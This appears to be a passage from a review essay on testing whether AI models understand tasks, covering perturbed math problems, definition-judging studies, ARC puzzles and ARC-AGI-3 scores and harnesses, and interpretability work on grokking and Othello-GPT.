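Mirzadeh and colleagues took the results as a sign that language models match patterns instead of reasoning. The evidence from questions with new numbers is weak. Critics pointed out that the original scores came from only 100 questions, and Mirzadeh and colleagues grant that these drops are not significant under the critics' statistical assumptions. The drops in the last column are much too large to be explained by chance.

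Arithmetic slips don't explain the low scores on the harder versions either. Gemma2-9b-it got 97.1% of its individual calculations right on the questions with two extra conditions. If each answer took six calculations, arithmetic errors alone would have left about 84% of its answers correct, but it got 42% right.

The same table already showed that language models differ too much for a single verdict. The two extra conditions cut Gemma2-9b-it's score by about half but barely changed that of o1-preview, an early reasoning model. In 2026 a model found the new 3SUM algorithm without human input, and an overseer would learn little about such a model from GPT-4's errors in two-digit addition. The experiments' method has remained more useful than their results. Altered problems are informative as long as a system without understanding would not have seen that kind of alteration before, but developers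 can train on each new kind once someone has published it.

### Correct definitions and damaged ones

In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) took 4,618 definitions from an international standard and made a false version of each, either by deleting a qualifying phrase or by swapping important words for related ones. For example, the standard defines standby redundancy as the use of spare elements that stay inoperative until a failure occurs in a primary element, and the false version left out "in a primary element". They then asked six models from 2025 and 2026 whether each definition was correct.

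The models caught the damage but failed to recognise the correct definitions, the opposite of what the researchers expected. GPT-5.2 without reasoning rejected 96.2% of the false definitions, but it also rejected 83.7% of the correct ones. The first figure alone is weak evidence of expert knowledge, because a program that rejected every definition would have caught all the false ones.

The table's fourth and last columns give likelihood ratios, calculated from the unrounded counts. The fourth shows how strongly a model's acceptance of a definition favours the definition being correct, and the last shows how strongly its rejection favours the definition being false.

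| Model | Correct ones accepted | False ones accepted | Worth of an acceptance | Worth of a rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning | 74.6% | 37.0% | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.8% | 5.6% | 6.8 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 33.2% | 3.9% | 8.4 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 32.9% | 10.4% | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.2% | 7.9% | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 16.3% | 3.8% | 4.3 | 1.1 |

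A user would have learned almost nothing from seeing GPT-5.2 reject a definition. This tendency to reject is also another possible explanation for why some 2025 models marked down their own answers, since a grader that finds fault with everything will mark down correct answers too.

Ejaz and colleagues conclude that reasoning doesn't consistently help and may hurt. They found 78 false definitions that both reasoning models accepted and at least one of the other models rejected. One of these, for standby redundancy, left out the condition that the spare starts when the primary element fails. GPT-5.2 approved the definition and supplied the condition in its explanation, without noting that it was missing.

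The 78 cases are weaker evidence than they seem. The four models without reasoning reject so many definitions that, if their verdicts were independent, 99.5% of the correct definitions would also be rejected by at least one of them. Someone who fills in a missing phrase without noticing has read carelessly but has shown that they know what the term means, and human proofreaders make the same mistake on subjects they know well. Reasoning also widened the gap between GPT-5.2's acceptance rates for correct and false definitions from 13 points to 29, so it made the model better at telling them apart overall.

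The test may have a simpler problem, because the prompt printed in the paper has a slot for the definition but none for the term. If the researchers did leave the term out, a model had to guess which term was being defined before it could judge whether the definition was missing anything.

### Questions at several levels

These studies vary the form of a question largely as each team saw fit. In *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines*, Barman, Caron and colleagues (2024) propose a more systematic approach. They treat understanding as an ability and sort questions into three levels. Questions at the first level require information, those at the second require an explanation that puts information together, and those at the third require an inference about what would have happened in different circumstances.

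For the sealed container of gas, a first-level question is what happens to the pressure when the gas is heated. A second-level question is why. A third-level question is what would have happened if one wall had been free to slide outwards. A lookup table of facts could answer the first, while the third is the kind of what-if question that Grimm and Woodward connect with understanding. Barman and colleagues propose that experts build collections of such questions for each field and use them to test both people and machines.

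*Does GPT Really Get It?* (Reid and Vempala, 2024) divides the scale more finely for algorithms. One example is Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others, which repeatedly replaces the larger number with the remainder from dividing it by the smaller. At the first level, a system finds the answer for 24 and 15. At the second, it shows its steps for a harder pair, and at the third, it writes a program. Reid and Vempala point out that a fixed script could do all three. The fourth level requires an explanation suited to a particular student, or an example with a given property.

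The fifth level is about changes. One question is whether doubling the larger number always makes the method take more divisions. It doesn't, because the method needs two divisions for 3 and 2 but only one for 6 and 2.

A system could find that counterexample by insight, or by trying small numbers until one worked. So a system that can run the alternatives can answer even the highest level of question by search. In *TempoBench* (2025), leading models could follow a rule-governed system from state to state, with at least 75% of steps correct, but did worse at identifying which conditions had caused an outcome. Two models without extended reasoning listed about 94% of the true causes, but only about 48% of the conditions they listed were causes. When given more than 20,000 tokens per problem, models began to search in much this way, simulating one branch after another to test what would have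 happened without each condition.

On an ability account, this may still count as understanding, since the system answers the what-if question. But an overseer also needs to know whether the method will be available next time. For example, nobody can simulate a patient with and without each of ten possible causes unless they already have a good model of the patient. Levels also describe the form of a question, not how a system reached its answer. The sliding wall is a stock example in physics teaching, so the answer may appear many times in a model's training data.

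### When the task hides the ability

Linguists since Noam Chomsky have distinguished competence, what someone is able to do, from performance, what they do on a given occasion. A person who knows the way to the station, for example, may still give poor directions over a bad telephone line. The psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that people who compare humans with machines often forget this distinction. A machine may fail because a superficial constraint keeps it from showing an ability it has, so a fair comparison puts humans and machines under similar constraints.

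*Anthropocentric Bias and the Possibility of Artificial Cognition* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) applies the point to language models. Asking a model whether a sentence is grammatical tests its competence in grammar, but also its ability to interpret the word "grammatical" and report a judgement. A tester can avoid these extra demands by checking whether the model assigns a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to an ungrammatical one.

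Someone could use this objection to excuse any failure, so it is useful only if it leads to predictions. If a side demand caused the failure, removing that demand should restore performance, and adding it to a task that doesn't require the concept should produce the same failures.

Extra conditions in the tasks may explain some of the failures in the potemkin results. To generate a literary example, a model might have to write about friendship, use dialogue and include the word "gravity" in the same piece. Some game-theory examples needed a table of payoffs in which no number appeared twice, or an equilibrium with exact probabilities. In game theory, 71% of the generated examples failed, but a model could understand these games perfectly and still repeat a number. Mancoridis and colleagues did not test models on the same conditions without the concepts, which would have shown how much of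 the failure the conditions caused.

Classifying involves no such conditions, and the models still got more than a quarter of the answers wrong. Their worst subject was psychological biases, where the correct answer was the majority view of three psychologists about a Reddit post, so some of the errors may be reasonable disagreements. Game theory has definite answers, yet six of the seven models got between 18% and 27% wrong. DeepSeek-R1, the only one trained to reason at length, got 9% wrong. The objection explains some of the failures well, but it is hard to see how an extra condition would lead a model to rhyme "soft" with "out".

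Wu and colleagues considered the objection. Their check, which asked GPT-4 for the next number, makes it unlikely that the model had simply misread the instructions. But 16 worked examples raised its score in base nine from 39% to 88%. The examples showed every step of the method, so the experiment can't establish whether they taught GPT-4 the ability or brought out one it already had.

Problems with irrelevant remarks may also test how a model handles a convention. In school problems every number usually matters, so a sensible reader tries to use them all. One question was how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. o1-preview subtracted the donations, as plenty of people would. If this convention fully explained the errors, models should have done better after seeing examples in which the correct solution ignores such a remark. Mirzadeh and colleagues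 gave eight such examples to two small models, and one did no better while the other did slightly worse.

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the 32-concept study on 2026 models, but two 2026 studies look for similar gaps. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compares deciding whether an answer is acceptable with listing all the acceptable answers. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus scored between 0.93 and 0.96 at judging on one simple kind of problem. Their listing scores were 0.26 and 0.08 lower, respectively. Both models also had a large gap on programming problems. Switching reasoning on closed the gap where the model could work through a rule. The objection predicts this result if the models had the competence but too little room to use it.

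*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) tests theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know and want. A model might correctly recognise that a shopper doesn't know the food in a tin has gone off, then predict that she will complain about it before opening the tin. On one set of stories, the gap between recognising a mental state and using it to predict or judge behaviour ranged from 21 to 72 percentage points. A Llama model scored 99.4% on recognising mental states and 27.5% on using them. Extra help in the prompt and further training each recovered part of the loss. The recovery from prompting is better evidence that a model already had the ability, because further training can add an ability as well as uncover one.

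If a hospital's software overlooks a drug interaction when it drafts a prescription, the patient comes to the same harm whether or not the software can explain that interaction when a doctor asks about it. The distinction between competence and performance matters when the hospital tries to fix the fault. A better prompt or more time to reason may help if the software has the ability but didn't use it in that task, but neither will help if it lacks the ability.

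## Tests that measure how quickly a system learns a new task

Altered problems stop being informative once developers have trained their systems on the alterations. Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, designed his ARC puzzles to avoid this by giving each puzzle its own rule. A solver has to work out the rule from a few examples, so stored answers and practised methods should help little. Chollet and his colleagues have published three versions because search and training kept raising scores on the earlier ones.

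### A new rule in every puzzle

An ARC puzzle usually gives the solver about three pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver then gets a new first grid and must produce its partner with every cell correct. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) explains that the puzzles require no language or factual knowledge, only ideas that children typically acquire before age four, such as objects and simple counting.

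Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs yearly contests on the puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the first contest, in 2020, drew 913 teams. The winner solved about 20% of the private puzzles by brute-force search. Such a program tries chains of hand-written operations, such as "mirror the grid" or "keep only the largest shape", and keeps any chain that turns the first grid of every example into the second. With 100 operations there are a million chains of three steps but a trillion chains of six, so the search runs out of time on complicated rules. With only a few examples to check against, it may also stop at a chain that fits them by accident.

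Programs like this dominated the contests for three years, while language models did badly. Chollet said that their scores had risen only from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024 (quoted in Willison, 2024). OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which had trained on the public puzzles, then scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. The gain from extra computation suggests that o3 relied partly on some kind of search, but we can't tell from the scores how much.

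A compressor can solve some of these puzzles too. CompressARC, a network with only 76,000 parameters, starts untrained on each puzzle and looks for a short description of it by gradual adjustment, without branching search. Chollet and colleagues report that it solved 20% of a set of first-version puzzles. The 2020 winner solved about the same share of a different set, so a score of 20% is little evidence of which method produced it. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger combine search and compression in a program that searches for the rule that best compresses the examples. It solved 13% of the public puzzles in the harder second version, using about 30 seconds of processor time on each.

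That second version, ARC-AGI-2, appeared in March 2025. Its puzzles take people about five minutes each, up from 30 seconds in the first version. The winner of the 2025 contest scored 24%. Many entrants used what Chollet and colleagues call refinement loops. In one common form, a language model writes a program for the puzzle, runs it on the examples and uses the errors to write a better one. One such loop raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%, and its cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31.

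Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that by December 2026 four teams had passed 85% and the winner had reached 91.25%. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) describes a contest system that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard using agents that write and test programs. Frieder credits many design choices rather than any single component. Search over programs, the method that won in 2020, is therefore still part of a leading system, but a language model now proposes the programs, so the system needs to test far fewer.

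### Right answers from unintended rules

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, examined the rules behind the answers. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler puzzles built around 16 concepts, such as inside and outside. They asked o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, which newer models have since surpassed, to state a rule in words along with each answer. An earlier study had collected people's answers and rules for the same puzzles.

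o3 solved 77% of the puzzles, or 76% when it could also run Python programs, while people solved 73%. The researchers then compared each rule with the one the puzzle's designers had in mind. In the setting with Python, about 27% of o3's correct answers rested on an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% of people's.

In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to take the colours that appear least often, sort them by number and return the second smallest. Sorting was possible because models normally receive ARC grids as numbers, with an arbitrary code from 0 to 9 for each colour. Both rules give 5 for a row that reads 2, 5, 8, but if the row reads 5, 2, 8, the correct answer is 2 and Claude's rule still gives 5. The rule fitted all the examples and gave the right answer on the test, so the problem did not show in the score.

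Beger and colleagues do not call such rules incorrect, because many rules can fit the same few examples. But a rule about code numbers would give different answers if somebody renumbered the colours, even though the puzzle would look the same. People worked from pictures, so they had no code numbers to exploit. Nobody has tested whether people would use the same shortcuts if they saw only numbers.

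The comparison with people is also less certain than it looks, because the researchers could not classify about 19% of the rules behind people's correct answers. If all of those rules were intended ones, people solved about 68% of the puzzles in the intended way. If none were, they solved about 54% that way, no better than o3's 55%. The true figure is probably closer to 68%, since an unclear description is often a good rule written down in a hurry.

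A model's stated rule might also differ from the method it used. Beger and colleagues found that answers matched the rules given with them in over 90% of the cases examined, whether the answer was right or wrong. That makes the rules reasonable evidence of the method, but a model could still find an answer one way and then describe a different rule that fits it.

A model may also use different kinds of rule on the same puzzle. Each model tried 48 puzzles three times, and its rule fell into the same category all three times in only about 55% of the cases the researchers could compare. Some of that variation may come from the classification, since two people judging the same rule agreed about 85% of the time. But an overseer who sees a model use the intended rule once should not assume that it would use that rule again.

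With images the error ran the other way. All the models in the table could run Python.

| Model | Solved, as numbers | Solved, as images | Intended rule stated, as images |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

The models often recognised the right idea but failed to draw the answer, partly because they misjudged the size of the grid. The score therefore overstated their understanding of the puzzles when they worked from numbers and understated it when they worked from images.

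### Ten chances to get a rule wrong

When a puzzle has only one test grid, a system can pass with an unintended rule that happens to work on that grid. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates new puzzles, each with ten test grids, around the same 16 concepts. They checked all 1,600 puzzles by hand and tested a range of models whose parameters are public. They left out the strongest commercial models, so the results don't show what the best AI systems could do in late 2026.

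The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the test grids right. It did well on puzzles about the centre of a grid (83%) and badly on those about counting (33%). It got all ten grids right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

How damning that last figure is depends heavily on how the errors are distributed. If the model had an independent 63% chance of solving each grid, it would get all ten right about 1% of the time. If it solved every grid when it had the puzzle's rule and none when it didn't, it would get all ten right on 63% of the puzzles. The actual result lies between these extremes. A model that found the right rule for 70% of the puzzles, but slipped on one grid in ten while applying it, would match both reported figures closely. So would a model with many rules that work on some grids and fail on others. To tell these two models apart, a researcher would have to look at the wrong answers,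 since a slip might change a few cells while a wrong rule should produce errors with a pattern.

Mondorf and colleagues also compared the models' internal activity on different puzzles. Puzzles tended to group by operation, such as recolouring, removing or moving objects, rather than by concepts such as inside and outside. The models had therefore found something that very different puzzles share, but it was not what the designers had in mind. This is only weak evidence that the models lacked the designers' concepts, because a solver needs to know both which objects to change and how to change them, and could sensibly sort puzzles by either.

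### A score that counts moves

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. To win, a player has to experiment to work out what each action does, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed.

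The designers took several precautions against search. They ran programs that chose random actions for up to a million steps, to make sure such programs could not beat any level after the introductory one. To keep the games from resembling one another, they also compared program lengths. Two games probably had too much in common if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

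The score also penalises trial and error. If people need h actions to complete a level and a machine needs a, the machine's score for that level is

(h / a)²,

with a cap on the credit for beating people. The human figure is roughly the median for those who finished the level, and later levels count for more. The table shows the score where people need 10 actions.

| Machine's actions | Score for the level |
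|---|---|
| 10 | 100% |
| 12 | 69% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 4% |
| 100 | 1% |

In official tests, the foundation stops a run at five times the human action count, so a machine that needed 100 actions would in practice score nothing.

Only actions in the game count towards this score. A model can reason and run any tools it has for as long as its budget allows without using up any actions. A system that has worked out how a game behaves can therefore try thousands of plans in its own simulation and play only the best one. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, did something close to this when testers gave it a place to run code. In a maze game with guards, it wrote programs to find routes, handle fights and predict the guards' patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what happened.

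The score thus discourages blind search in the game but doesn't penalize search inside a simulation. This distinction makes sense if the aim is to detect understanding, because a system can't plan in a simulation until it has worked out enough of the rules to build one, and it has to do so from few observations.

### Winning a level on a wrong theory

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among the leading models, at 0.5%. ARC Prize soon reviewed 160 recordings of the next generation of models, which did no better. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* concludes that "beating a level is not the same as understanding it".

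In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions while working from the false premise that a click teleported its character. The mistake did not matter on that level, so an overseer who saw only that level would have seen a clean win. The second level required the player to push objects and match shapes. Opus kept the false premise, planned to click on each target because of it, and never recovered.

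The recordings also showed that models with similar scores had different weaknesses. According to ARC Prize, Opus 4.7 compressed its observations into a confident but wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 failed to compress them at all. In a game based on mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 correctly named the mirror effect but kept considering Tetris, Frogger and Pong instead of acting on it. AI agents read the recordings first, and a person checked their findings. The GPT-5.5 recordings came from a special mode that encouraged the model to explain itself, so they may not be typical of its play in the official test.

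By September, however, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, on the adapted setup described below. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that the foundation had expected machines to need many more actions than people, even in games the machines could solve. Instead, once a leading model "understands" a game's mechanics (ARC Prize's quotation marks), it generally plays about as efficiently as people do.

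This is better evidence of understanding than a win alone, because a player with a wrong theory would usually waste moves. But it is evidence only about these games. Their rules are fixed and involve no chance, so a single well-chosen action can establish what a key does. By contrast, a doctor who gives a patient a drug and sees an improvement can't tell from that alone whether the drug caused it, because the patient might have improved anyway.

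In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of language models, grants that Astra builds symbolic models of the games but says nobody yet knows how robust this ability is.

A score near 100% also means playing considerably better than a typical member of the public. The human baseline for each level is the median among only the people who finished it, and squaring the ratio further lowers the score of anyone slower than that median. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score about 48% on the public games.

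### The model and its memory

The table gives scores on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games, which the foundation uses to test commercial models but does not publish. The standard setup is the same for every company, while the adapted setup lets a model use memory features its developer designed for it.

| Model (2026) | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March) | 0.5% | not reported |
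| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | not reported |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *Results* also lists 97.7% for Fable 5.2, without naming the setup. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two figures came from different setups. On the standard setup alone, Astra still scored about eight times as high as Sol. The best standard-setup score in the table rose from 0.5% to 81.2% in eight months, so changes to the setup can't explain that rise.

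The setup explains much of the rest. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the original setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest part of the record once the record grew too long. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and the brief notes it had written, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again at each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the oldest material with summaries, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output.

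OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's later tests of Astra found an even larger effect. Those tests also cast some doubt on the earlier diagnosis of GPT-5.5. A model that forgets its reasoning after every move might well keep reconsidering whether it is playing Tetris, even if it could have stuck to the right idea with a better memory.

Astra's results can also serve as a version of the test in which an overseer cuts a system's search budget. On the standard setup, its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. On the adapted setup, it stayed between 96.7% and 99.9%, even with reasoning switched off. An overseer who ran only the standard test would have concluded that Astra depended heavily on long reasoning, but much of that reasoning may have gone into recovering what it had forgotten. However, the adapted run with reasoning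 switched off cost $23,457, more than the $17,332 for the run with the most reasoning, so switching reasoning off may not have reduced the total work.

Astra's two scores belong to different systems, so it makes little sense to ask which is the real one. One system is a model that has to choose for itself what to write down, and the other is a model with a memory its developer built. A hospital should want the score for the system it will use, including its memory, tools and settings, and should test again if the supplier changes any of them. A researcher comparing models from different companies has more reason to prefer the score from the standard setup.

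Some additions do more than restore a memory. The *ARC-AGI-3* report gives the example of a setup built by outside researchers who had studied a few of the public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but stayed at 0% on another. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what they had seen and plan inside it. Their setup reached about 99% on the public games without changing any model's parameters. (It also played the games with low scores again using a second model, and kept the better result.)

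In such cases some of the understanding may belong to the people who designed the setup, as it did to Deep Blue's engineers. The setup's designers knew that writing down rules and testing them was a good way to play, so the model didn't have to discover this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rejects setups made for the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every customer. That rule suits a contest about general intelligence, but for an overseer concerned with one fixed task, a setup made for that task is a legitimate part of the product, as long as its designers didn't work from the test cases.

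The adapted setup performs better, but it also makes it harder to check for the kind of mistake that Opus 4.7 made about clicks. On the standard setup, testers can read the notes that Astra carries from turn to turn, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which records that the player is at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west. The adapted setup also carries forward reasoning that testers cannot see.

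### When developers aim at the test

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, which test how well a system learns new rules from examples. It scored 7.8% on the newly released ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a system learns new rules by experiment. Even with its memory restored, it reached only 38.3% on the public games. An overseer could therefore have inferred little from the first two scores about how well it would learn by experiment.

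One reason is that the games require skills the puzzles don't, such as exploring and choosing a goal. Another is that developers had years to work on the puzzles. The *ARC-AGI-3* report describes how training can undermine a test even when all its questions are secret. A developer has a model invent puzzles in the same style, solve them and check the solutions, then trains the model on the successful reasoning and repeats the process. After millions of these puzzles, the secret ones are no longer very unfamiliar to the model. This is close to the program Chollet imagined, which plays video games from stored situations, except that the model stores ways of reasoning rather than moves.

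The foundation believes that this has happened to the first two versions, by accident or on purpose. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". ARC's designers had assigned those colours to those numbers, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor any colours.

This is convincing evidence that Gemini had seen ARC material in training, but not that it had learned to solve puzzles from it, since the number code for the colours is widely available online. Chollet and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much the exposure raised the scores. Preliminary experiments by Beger and colleagues also suggest that models have adapted too closely to the standard code. Renumbering the colours and measuring how far scores fall would be a useful test.

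Faisal reports that a specialised model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard in 2026, well above the previous year's winning score on the private puzzles. Nobody would expect such a model to write software or diagnose a patient. A system can therefore score moderately well by being prepared for these puzzles specifically, even though Chollet designed them to reward general ability.

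The foundation made ARC-AGI-3's private games harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them. It does not report official scores on the public games. To show why, it released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying people's moves, which is the simplest form of lookup table. These precautions make it less likely that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% by memorising games. They don't rule out training on many invented games in a similar style, and outsiders can't inspect the training data to check.

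The foundation's remedy is to keep replacing its tests. Chollet has said that general intelligence will have arrived when people can no longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. ARC-AGI-4, which the foundation plans to release in early 2027, will require systems to come up with new ideas instead of applying known ones.

An overseer can use the same remedy on a smaller scale. If a hospital writes test cases from recent patients and never publishes them, no developer could have trained on them. But the hospital may get only a few uses from each case, because sending it to a supplier's servers creates some risk that it will end up in the training data. The foundation accepts that risk for the 55 semi-private games on which it tests commercial models, and keeps another 55 for contest entries, which run without internet access.

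## What inspecting a model's internals adds

Even when a hospital tests diagnostic software on its own unpublished cases, it sees only the software's answers. Researchers with access to a network's parameters can study how it computes its answers, which is the aim of mechanistic interpretability. They have shown in detail how one small network went from using stored answers to using a general method. In larger models, they have mostly found several methods working at once.

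### Reading a network and changing it

For each input, every layer of a network produces a long list of numbers, its activations. A probe is a separate program that researchers train to read a particular fact from those numbers. To find out whether diagnostic software registers that a patient smokes, they could collect its activations for thousands of patients, label each list "smoker" or "non-smoker", and train a probe to tell them apart. The simplest type, a linear probe, calculates

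w · x + b,

where x is the list of activations, w is a list of weights and b is a single number. It answers "smoker" if the total is positive. If the probe also works on new patients, the activations contain information about smoking.

Even if a probe can detect from the software's activations that a patient smokes, the software may not use that information. It has processed the whole record, so its activations may also carry traces of details such as the patient's postcode. The probe may also be detecting the patient's sex instead of smoking if most of the smokers in its examples were men.

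An intervention changes a model's activations without changing its input. Researchers could shift the activations until the probe classifies the patient as a non-smoker, even though the record still lists them as a smoker. If the software then lowers its estimated probability of lung cancer but not of a broken wrist, its diagnosis depended on its internal representation of smoking. The answer has to change in the way the researchers predicted, because damaging almost any part of a network will change some answers. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, David Freeborn likewise distinguishes probes, which mainly show that information is present, from interventions, which show that behaviour depends on it.

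*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a 2024 intervention on Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic's researchers had found a pattern of activity in the model that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, whether the bridge was mentioned in English or another language or shown in a picture. When they fixed this activity at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. This shows that the pattern can control what the model writes, but a setting so far above normal is weaker evidence of what the pattern does in everyday use.

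### A network that stopped memorising

In modular addition, numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. With a modulus of 113, 55 + 71 comes to 126, which wraps round to 13. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a small model of the same kind as today's language models, on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to almost 100%. Researchers call this kind of late jump grokking.

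From the final scores, an overseer could infer that the network had stopped relying on stored answers, but not what it was doing instead. Nanda and colleagues found that it turns each number a into an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k sets how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 go round the circle. It combines the cosines and sines of the two angles using an identity from school trigonometry:

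cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb).

A similar identity gives the sine. The network then gives each possible answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)),

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. The wrapping needs no extra step, since an angle that passes a full circle starts again from zero.

On a single circle, the correct answer, 13, barely outscores its neighbors. It scores 1 when k = 1, while 12 and 14 both score 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores from five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, 13 scores 5 and no other answer scores more than 2.6, because an answer that scores high on some circles scores low on others.

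Nanda and colleagues confirmed this account by intervening on the network. When they removed the activity that carried these five frequencies, the network did worse than random guessing. When they removed every other frequency from its final scores, its error fell by 70%. They also replaced the activity of 433 of its 512 neurons with simple trigonometric formulas, and its accuracy did not change.

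They could then follow the change from one method to the other during training.

| Passes through the data | Training sums | Unseen sums | Inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | soon all correct | low accuracy | stored answers |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | all correct | low accuracy | the circle method forms |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | all correct | rises to almost 100% | the stored answers disappear |

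In the middle period the scores hardly changed, but removing the five frequencies increasingly hurt the network's performance on the training sums. The network was replacing its stored answers with calculation, which an overseer could not have seen from the scores alone. This is the clearest evidence that inspection can reveal something an ordinary test misses.

The change happened only when training included weight decay, a penalty for large parameters, or a similar penalty. The circle method needs smaller parameters than storing the answers does, so the penalty favours it. This fits Queloz and Beckmann's argument that a learner finds compact models only under some pressure to be compact.

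The analysis also relied on hindsight. The researchers knew which five frequencies to follow because they had already reverse-engineered the trained network, largely by hand, and they could not have predicted when the jump would come.

Even for this task, researchers have disagreed about what networks learn. A later study found that some networks average the two points on the circle instead of adding the angles. It called this method the "pizza", to distinguish it from the "clock" that Nanda and colleagues had found, and some networks used both. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both are versions of a more abstract method, which narrows down the answer by combining several partial clues. For example, if a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and of 10 when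 divided by 13, it must be 10. An overseer does not need to settle this dispute, because on either description the network calculates answers it has never seen.

### A board inside a network

In the game of Othello, a move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, and a single move can trap lines in several directions. The trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network called Othello-GPT to continue lists of moves without showing it a board or the rules. They left one opening out of its training, which excluded about a quarter of all possible games, and the network still chose legal moves in games that began with that opening.

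Li and colleagues trained a probe for each of the 64 squares to classify it as black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly. Probes that were small neural networks had error rates as low as 1.7%, but they might have computed the board themselves instead of reading it from the model. The same kind of probe failed on an untrained copy of the model, which is a reason to doubt this.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found a simpler explanation for why linear probes had failed. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. The players alternate, so the same activity stands for a black disc on one turn and a white disc on the next, and no linear probe for "black" could work on both. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" read the board almost perfectly.

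Both teams also intervened on the network's internals. When Li and colleagues changed the colour of a disc in its internal record, the network switched to moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no real game could produce that board. We would not expect this from a network that merely continued familiar lists of moves.

Later doubts concern how accurate the internal board is and how much the network relies on it. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) object that probes for separate squares can't measure whether a network has grasped the layout of the whole board. They retested the hypothesis with other methods on several types of model, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and still found support for it. According to Beckmann and Queloz, the different models developed very similar internal boards.

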